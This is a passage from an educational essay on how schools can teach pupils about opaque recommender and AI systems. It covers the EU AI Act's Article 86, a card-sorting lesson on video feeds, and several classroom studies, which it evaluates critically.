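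The EU AI Act's right to an explanation applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and university admissions. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it excludes safety components in infrastructure such as roads and power supplies. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, not the company that built it. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions cover only those made without human involvement.

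An explanation made up of node numbers would presumably not count as meaningful. But the article does not explicitly require a statement of what would have changed the outcome. It also applies only after a decision, so a student planning their studies around GOV-1 would have no right to ask how it works.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally applies already, but it will probably have little effect until December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which also applies to Article 86. But an amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. These include the rules on which systems count as high-risk and the duty of developers to give users the information they need to explain a decision.

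Even then, Article 86 may not cover every system. Under the amended text, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank that keeps using an old credit model without significant design changes might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

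## What can be taught about opaque systems

A right to an explanation is of little use to people who don't know what to ask or can't tell a useful answer from an empty one. Schools can teach both skills. What else they can teach about a system depends on why it is opaque to the pupils.

### What each kind of opacity leaves to teach

When opacity is accidental, somebody could find out the missing facts, and often the teacher can supply them. A pupil who doesn't know that YouTube uses their watch history to recommend videos can learn it in a minute.

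If a company keeps a fact secret, teachers can't teach it, but they can teach who holds it and how to ask for it. In the EU, for example, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Pupils should also learn that the company may not have a complete answer, as the Facebook engineers' testimony showed.

When a system's opacity is essential, no lesson will enable pupils to follow its calculation, and its engineers can't follow it either. A teacher can still explain what type of mechanism the system uses, show pupils how to test what it does, and tell them what remains unknown about it.

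| Why the pupil does not know | A question of this kind | What to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has told them | Does the app use my watch history? | The fact |
| The company keeps it secret | Does the app promote some clips on purpose? | Who holds the answer, and how to ask for it |
| Nobody wrote it down | Where is all the data about me? | What a good record would contain |
| Nobody can follow the calculation | Why did this clip come before that one? | The type of mechanism, how to test it, and what remains unknown |

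It is useful to teach pupils what nobody knows about a system. A pupil who knows that engineers often can't say in words why a model ranked one clip above another will be more careful about trusting the one-line reason shown on the screen.

Teachers need to be careful with the phrase "nobody understands this". Engineers understand much of what a class can't cover in eight lessons, and pupils would understand some of it after another year of mathematics. A teacher who means "we don't have time for this" should say so, because otherwise pupils will think that nobody understands the system.

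### A lesson on a video feed

The 45-minute lesson sketched below applies the distinction to pupils' own video feeds. Nobody has tested the whole lesson, but its opening comes from a teaching unit on film recommendations in Höper and Schulte (2024), *Empowering Students for the Data-Driven World*.

1. Pupils work in pairs for ten minutes. Each writes down three videos the other might like, asks two questions, and then revises the list. They discuss which answers helped.
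2. For the next ten minutes, each pair writes claims about how their own feeds work, one per card.
3. The class spends fifteen minutes sorting the cards into three columns: known, withheld, and unknown to anyone. Whoever places a card has to give a reason.
4. In the last ten minutes, each pair picks a card and writes down what to do next.

The cards might include these:

| Claim | Column | Reason | Next step |
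|---|---|---|---|
| "It uses what I watched before" | Known | YouTube's help page says so | Clear the history and see what changes |
| "It says I commented on similar videos, so I must have" | Known, but perhaps false | TikTok gave this reason to an account that had never commented | Look through your own comments |
| "Copying a link counts more than a like" | Depends on the app | X has published its weights, but another company may not have | Look for published weights, or ask for them |
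| "They push some videos on purpose" | Withheld | Staff could read any such rule | Ask the company which rules change the order |
| "One number in my profile means I like knives" | Unknown to anyone | Training set the numbers, and nobody gave them meanings | Test what the feed does |
| "I only like clock videos because the feed kept showing them" | Unknown to anyone | Nobody knows what you would have watched otherwise | Find out whether anyone has run an experiment with many users |

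The arguments over where to put a card are probably the most useful part. For example, "They push some videos on purpose" belongs under "withheld", even if it turns out to be false, because people at the company know whether such a rule exists. Some pupils will want to put it under "unknown" because they have seen no evidence either way.

Cards in the third column need a date, because they may have to move to another column after later research. This happened with the question of whether a language model uses "Texas" to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", which moved because of circuit tracing.

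The class should also ask whether anyone has tried to find out, because a company may say "nobody knows" when it has never checked.

In a later lesson, the class could test the feed. Suppose pupils want to know whether an app responds to how long someone watches. The teacher sets up two new accounts with the same settings. On the first, the pupils watch every cooking clip to the end and skip everything else after two seconds. On the second, they skip everything after two seconds. They then count the cooking clips among the next 50 on each account, and find 21 on the first and 6 on the second.

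Two feeds may differ that much by chance, so the class needs more accounts that it treats exactly like the second one. If these each show between 4 and 8 cooking clips, watching time probably made the difference. If one of them shows 19, the test has shown very little. Even a clear result would establish only that watching time matters, not why a particular clip came first.

### Explanatory models

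Teachers can't cover every app their pupils use, and the apps change. In *Learning an Explanatory Model of Data-Driven Technologies can Lead to Empowered Behavior*, Höper, Schulte and Mühling (2024) propose teaching an explanatory model, a simplified account of how a type of system works that learners can use to interpret real systems.

Programming teachers already use a similar model called a notional machine, a simplified picture of what a computer does when it runs a program. They drop it once students understand the real behaviour, whereas an explanatory model is itself what pupils are supposed to learn.

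The model covers data-driven technologies, meaning software that depends heavily on data about its users. It has three parts:

- **Data collection** is explicit when users knowingly provide the data, such as a name or a search term. It is implicit when the software records or infers the data in the background, such as how often someone replays a clip.
- **Data models about users** are what the software builds from this data and uses to predict what people will like or do. The pupils' questionnaire calls such a model a "digital doppelgänger".
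- **Purposes** are primary when they serve the feature in front of the user, such as choosing the next clip. They are secondary when they serve the provider in other ways, such as targeted advertising.

This gives pupils questions to ask about any app, but it doesn't explain how a feed ranks videos. The answers to these questions will often fall into different columns of the video-feed lesson. For example, explicit data is usually known, while a company may well withhold its secondary purposes.

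The unit that Höper and colleagues tested uses film recommendations. Pupils work through a document of text and runnable code that recommends films to them from real people's ratings. It uses a method called k-nearest neighbours, which looks for the *k* people whose ratings are most similar to the pupil's. A small example with *k* = 1 shows the idea:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
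| Pupil | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Viewer 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Viewer 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

One common measure of the distance between two people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their ratings.

Distance to viewer 1 = √((5 − 5)² + (1 − 2)²) = 1

Distance to viewer 2 = √((5 − 1)² + (1 − 5)²) ≈ 5.7

Viewer 1 is nearer, so the software predicts that the pupil will give film C a 5 and recommends it. The pupils can check every step.

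The pupils then hold a panel discussion about an imaginary paywall that uses predictions of their taste in films. From the same 5 that put film C at the top of the list, the company could also infer that this pupil would pay more to see it. Pupils who have calculated the 5 themselves may find it easier to see that it can be used for both purposes. In the last part of the unit, the pupils apply the model to apps they choose.

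### What pupils learned from the explanatory model

Höper and Schulte tried out an eight-lesson version with 58 pupils aged 13 to 15 in two classes, then interviewed six of them. The researchers asked these pupils about search engines, which the lessons had not covered. All six gave examples of data that a search engine collects explicitly and implicitly, although some found it hard to explain implicit collection in general terms.

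The pupils gave four kinds of reasons why the topic mattered to them. It was connected to their everyday lives, it was interesting or useful to know what happens inside the apps, it helped them understand their own role when using the apps, and it made them see their use of the apps differently. One boy said he now sometimes clicks "decline" if the app still works afterwards.

Six interviews can show what kinds of value pupils may see in the lessons, but not how common each kind is. Pupils may also have been polite to a researcher who had designed the unit. Nobody tested what they knew before the lessons or observed how they used their apps afterwards.

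The larger study by Höper and colleagues had 93 pupils aged about 15 to 16, in six classes at four schools in Germany and Switzerland. The pupils filled in the same questionnaire before and after six to eight lessons. Part of the questionnaire was about an imaginary social network, SocialNet.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named data that the app collects implicitly | 18 (19%) | 40 (43%) |
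| Named a primary purpose | 33 (35%) | 61 (66%) |
| Named a secondary purpose | 54 (58%) | 43 (46%) |
| Average score on ten true-or-false statements about user models | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Average intention to look into what apps do with data (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Had no advice for a friend with a new phone, or thought nothing would help | 23 (25%) | 20 (22%) |
| Advised the friend to take a specific action | 17 (18%) | 26 (28%) |

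More than twice as many pupils named implicit data after the lessons as before, a substantial improvement on something many of them had not thought of. The true-or-false scores improved less. Guessing would give an average of 5, and after several weeks the pupils scored about two points above that.

The results for purposes are more surprising, because fewer pupils named any secondary purpose, such as personalised advertising, after the lessons, although one of the unit's four parts was about such purposes. The pupils still clearly improved on the scale used by Höper and colleagues, who rank an answer that names only a secondary purpose below one that names a primary purpose. They do so because they consider the secondary purposes that pupils named rather superficial.

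The pupils may just have written down what was freshest in their minds. Still, "advertising" is a better answer than "choosing my posts" to the question of whose aim the feed serves. The unit seems to have been better at teaching how such systems work than at keeping pupils aware of the company's motives.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from other lessons or from answering the same questions twice. The pupils' motivation to look into what apps do with data did not change significantly, and their intention to do so remained below the middle of the scale. The "empowered behavior" in the paper's title refers to the pupils' advice to a friend, which was measured with a single question. More pupils could suggest something to do, which is encouraging, but the study doesn't show that they did it themselves.

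### How it is built and what it is for

Teaching motives together with the mechanism is one way to keep them in view. *ARIadne* (Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte, 2024) applies this to digital artefacts. Its framework pairs an artefact's "architecture", which includes its hardware, algorithms and protocols, with its "relevance", which includes its functions, its purposes in society and the values attached to it.

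It builds on a philosophical theory that technical objects have a dual nature, made up of a mechanism and a purpose. Describing only the mechanism leaves out what makes the object a tool, and describing only the purpose treats the object as a black box.

X's ranking rule counts copying a post's link 40 times as much as liking it. "The software multiplies the probability of a copied link by 40" is about architecture, while "The feed is supposed to show people posts they value" is about relevance. A teacher could connect the two by explaining that, because copied links count so much, a post that few people like can still come first if enough people are likely to pass it on. The pupil can then predict which posts will do well and ask whether people value those posts. The company's reason for choosing 40 would still go in the "withheld" column.

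People don't necessarily give both halves when they explain something. TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning* describes an experiment with 72 participants, some of whom explained a board game to listeners who pretended not to know it. When the listeners showed interest in the game's meaning or use, the share of statements about these rose from 28% to 40%, so most of what the explainers said was still about something else.

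### The board-game experiment

Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, tested whether joining the two halves helps the listener. They used the same game, Quarto!, which has 16 pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow. Players take turns placing a piece on a four-by-four board, but the opponent chooses which piece. The first player to complete a line of four pieces that share a feature wins.

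Five trained student assistants explained the game to 104 adults who did not know it, nearly all of them young university students. One group heard mainly about the pieces and rules, another mainly about goals and strategy, and the third heard about both and how they are connected. An explainer might connect them by saying that because you choose your opponent's piece, you must not hand over a tall one when three tall pieces are in a line with a free fourth space.

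Afterwards, the listeners answered 25 agree-or-disagree questions about the game. They also answered six questions about what to do in a position they were shown, which measured "enabledness", Terfloth and colleagues' term for knowing how.

The researchers expected the rules group to know more facts and the strategy group to play better, but the two groups did about equally well on both measures. The third group did no better on the facts, but it did better on the game positions than the other two groups combined (F(1,102) = 4.83, p = .030), by a little under half a standard deviation.

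This is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- A comparison of all three groups separately found no significant difference in enabledness (p = .087). The researchers had planned the comparison with the other two groups combined, but it is the only one that clearly favours the joined explanation.
- They left out two people who had failed an attention check. This is normal practice, but with those two included the effect is no longer significant (p = .111).
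- The six questions did not measure one thing very consistently (Cronbach's alpha was .49, where 1 would be perfect). Terfloth and colleagues argue that such noise hides real effects, so the true effect may be larger. That is true on average, but in a single small study noise can also exaggerate an effect that happens to reach significance.

The length of the explanations is a smaller concern. The rules explanations averaged about four and a half minutes and the joined ones about seven and a half. The strategy explanations were the longest, at over eight and a half minutes, but did not produce the same benefit.

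How well the result applies to software depends on the software. Anyone can learn all the rules of Quarto!, none of them are secret, and the purpose of the game is to win. The result probably applies best to software like a payroll program, where the rules are written down and a new clerk can learn them. A clerk who knew both how the pension deduction works and whom the tax exemption is meant to help might notice sooner that the two interact.

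A video feed differs from the experiment because the teacher can explain only part of the feed's architecture, and the company and the viewer may want different things from it. The feed's relevance includes the company's revenue, whereas in the experiment relevance mostly meant strategy. Terfloth and colleagues say it is an open question whether the benefit would persist, or even grow, for systems that are partly opaque and have disputed purposes.

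The experiment did resemble software in one way, since the game was not on the table and the listeners had to imagine what they could not see, as users do with a feed.

### Where each teaching tool puts the black box

Any tool simple enough for a classroom leaves something out. In *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education*, Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues (2021) argue that all approaches to teaching computing contain black boxes, and that choosing where to put them means choosing what children can explore.

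One of their examples is Google's Teachable Machine, a website where children can train an image classifier. They hold objects up to the camera, label the pictures, and see how confident the trained model is about a new picture. It takes no programming, so young children can use it, but the training stays hidden. Tedre and colleagues point out that the easier such a system is for beginners, the more of its mechanism it has to hide and the less students learn about how it works.

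| Teaching tool | What pupils can examine | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings and nearest neighbours | The ratings, the distances and the prediction | How a large service learns millions of parameters |
| Teachable Machine | The examples, the labels and the results | The training and the parameters |
| A decision tree drawn by hand | Every rule | What a model with no readable rules is like |
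| A network for two switches | Every parameter | Training, and the effect of size |

The hidden part of a system matters if it contains the answer to the pupils' question. A class that wants to know why a classifier fails on new pictures can learn much of the answer with Teachable Machine, because the cause is often in the training examples. Tedre and colleagues describe children whose mood recogniser stopped working when they moved it to a place with a different background. Other children designed an app to tell boys' voices from girls', which was unreliable because boys and girls of primary school age sound much alike. These children learned to test an opaque model and explain some of its failures without seeing its parameters.

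A class that wants to know how training changes the model needs a different tool. Tedre and colleagues report that high school students have programmed a simple object recogniser from scratch, so a system that is a black box to students at age ten can be one whose workings they understand at seventeen.

Pupils could also compare two tools with different hidden parts, but researchers rarely describe such lessons. *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education* (Whyte, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 84 school studies by whether pupils worked with hand-written rules or with data, and whether the models were transparent or opaque. In 57 studies, pupils stayed with one combination. In nine, they went straight from transparent rules to an opaque trained model. Only two studies included transparent work on data in between.

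In one of the two studies, pupils looked for useful features in pictures of leaves, built a decision tree by hand, and then examined Seek, an app that identifies leaves with an opaque model. This seems a very good way to teach the distinction, because the tree and the app do a similar job but pupils can read only the tree. But Whyte and colleagues did not compare how much pupils learned from each route, so it is still a guess that the gradual one works better.

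### A map of a real system

A teacher can map a real system instead of building a small model for teaching. Issa and Romeike did this in *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability* for PapagAI, a program that gives university students feedback on their reflective writing. Their "glass-box" map divides the program into modules and shows how a student's text passes through them and how each contributes to the final feedback score.

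A map like this removes opacity about how the parts fit together. A student can see, for instance, that one module judges the emotional tone of a text and another its depth, and can ask which of them lowered the score. The map doesn't show how the modules themselves work, some of which are trained models, but it may be enough for a student who wants to challenge a score.

Issa and Romeike tried the map in a course with about 200 students, along with short lessons on the AI methods involved, an overview of what happens to the data, and cards about ethics and limitations. The survey results cover only 18 students. After the course, 39% worried that AI could limit or misdirect people's autonomy, down from 60%, but 75% worried about privacy, up from 60%.

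It is hard to conclude much from these numbers. The survey asked about attitudes and did not test whether anyone understood PapagAI, and the map was only one of four materials. The two surveys probably had different respondents. In the first, 64.1% agreed that more degree courses should cover AI, a percentage that is impossible with 18 or fewer respondents. Some of the changes may therefore only reflect who answered.

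### Do simplified models give false confidence?

Someone might object that a little knowledge of this kind is worse than none. A pupil who has worked through the film example may believe that every recommendation comes from finding similar people, when only some recommenders work that way. One adolescent in the Belgian study made this mistake about an exercise recommender, and the film lesson would have made it more likely.

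The risk is real, and a test of knowledge alone could miss it. Suppose a pupil judges 20 statements about feeds before and after a course:

| | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 of 20 (60%) | 60% |
| After | 14 of 20 (70%) | 90% |

A pupil can learn something and become too sure of it. None of the school studies above measured such overconfidence directly. Höper and colleagues came closest by asking pupils how sure they were that they could find out what an app does with data. The pupils' confidence did not rise significantly, which is mildly reassuring.

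Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, discuss the same problem in terms of trust. They want pupils to have "calibrated" trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. In one encouraging study they cite, Chiang and Yin found that after brief instruction in machine learning, people relied on a model when it did well and were more cautious when its outputs were uncertain or flawed. In another study, knowledge of AI lowered people's trust in medical AI, while general digital skills raised it. But lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system too much.

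Haritz and colleagues also report that very experienced users may rely on AI too much, and suggest that this is because they have used it a lot without learning how it fails.

The ICE-T proposal combines three ideas. Pupils meet the same concept through actions, pictures and symbols. They use a system, then modify it, then create their own. Throughout, they have to explain why the system behaves as it does. In one example, they sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree, and then write the tree as a program.

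Haritz and colleagues argue that lessons like this are needed, citing a review of 126 school activities. Of these, 89 involved supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and in 69 of the 89, pupils used a model but did not change how it works. A second review, of 133 activities, found only four that looked at the same algorithm from both technical and social perspectives.

Nobody has evaluated whether ICE-T improves trust, and Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a hypothesis. They rely partly on experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people often rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake but were more willing to use it if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Whether that willingness is good depends on the algorithm, since pupils may also trust a bad one because they have adjusted it.

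Teaching students where a model stops working, along with the model itself, is probably the best protection against false confidence. Physics teachers do this with the pendulum when they explain that the simple formula holds only for small swings. A computing teacher could finish the film example by adding a rule that triples one film's score. The nearest neighbours would stay the same but would no longer explain the list.

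Teachers could also include a few exam questions whose correct answer is "the company has not said" or "nobody knows", and ask pupils how sure they are of each answer.

### Whose job is it?

Another objection is that lessons like these make children responsible for a problem that companies created and regulators are supposed to solve. A pupil can't remove a hidden rule by understanding feeds better.

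The questionnaire that Höper and colleagues used illustrates the concern. When pupils gave advice to a friend with a new phone, "you can't do anything" counted as the lowest level of empowerment, while examples of the highest were hiding an email address, blocking trackers and giving away as little information as possible. These are sensible precautions, but each leaves the company free to carry on as before. For some questions, such as whether a company secretly promotes certain clips, "you can't do anything" is a fair answer for a 15-year-old acting alone.

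Avoiding the apps may not be realistic either. Höper and Schulte cite research suggesting that some young people fear being left out if they behave differently from their friends.

Having pupils work out a hidden ranking rule by experiment also gives them work that the company should do. Eight 45-minute lessons take six hours, or 150 hours of pupils' time for a class of 25, whereas the company could publish the rule in a few minutes. The lessons would be a poor use of school time, except as practice in running experiments.

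Disclosure works only if somebody uses it. Hardly any of the patients whom UnitedHealth refused care appealed, although most appeals succeeded. Publishing more about the model would not have helped patients who did not know they could appeal or thought it was pointless. Teaching people how to ask questions and appeal makes it harder for a company to rely on their silence, though it does not excuse UnitedHealth.

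The objection is a good one against lessons that mainly teach pupils to protect themselves, but it is weaker against lessons that teach them what they are entitled to know and from whom. It is a reason to spend more time on the "withheld" column than existing materials seem to, and to accept "this is the company's job" as an answer when it is correct.

Schools choose much of the software their pupils use, so they can also act on that answer. Before buying a program that recommends exercises, a school can ask the seller what data the program uses, whether a simpler model would do nearly as well, and who can explain a recommendation that looks wrong. A class that has done the card-sorting lesson could help write the questions.
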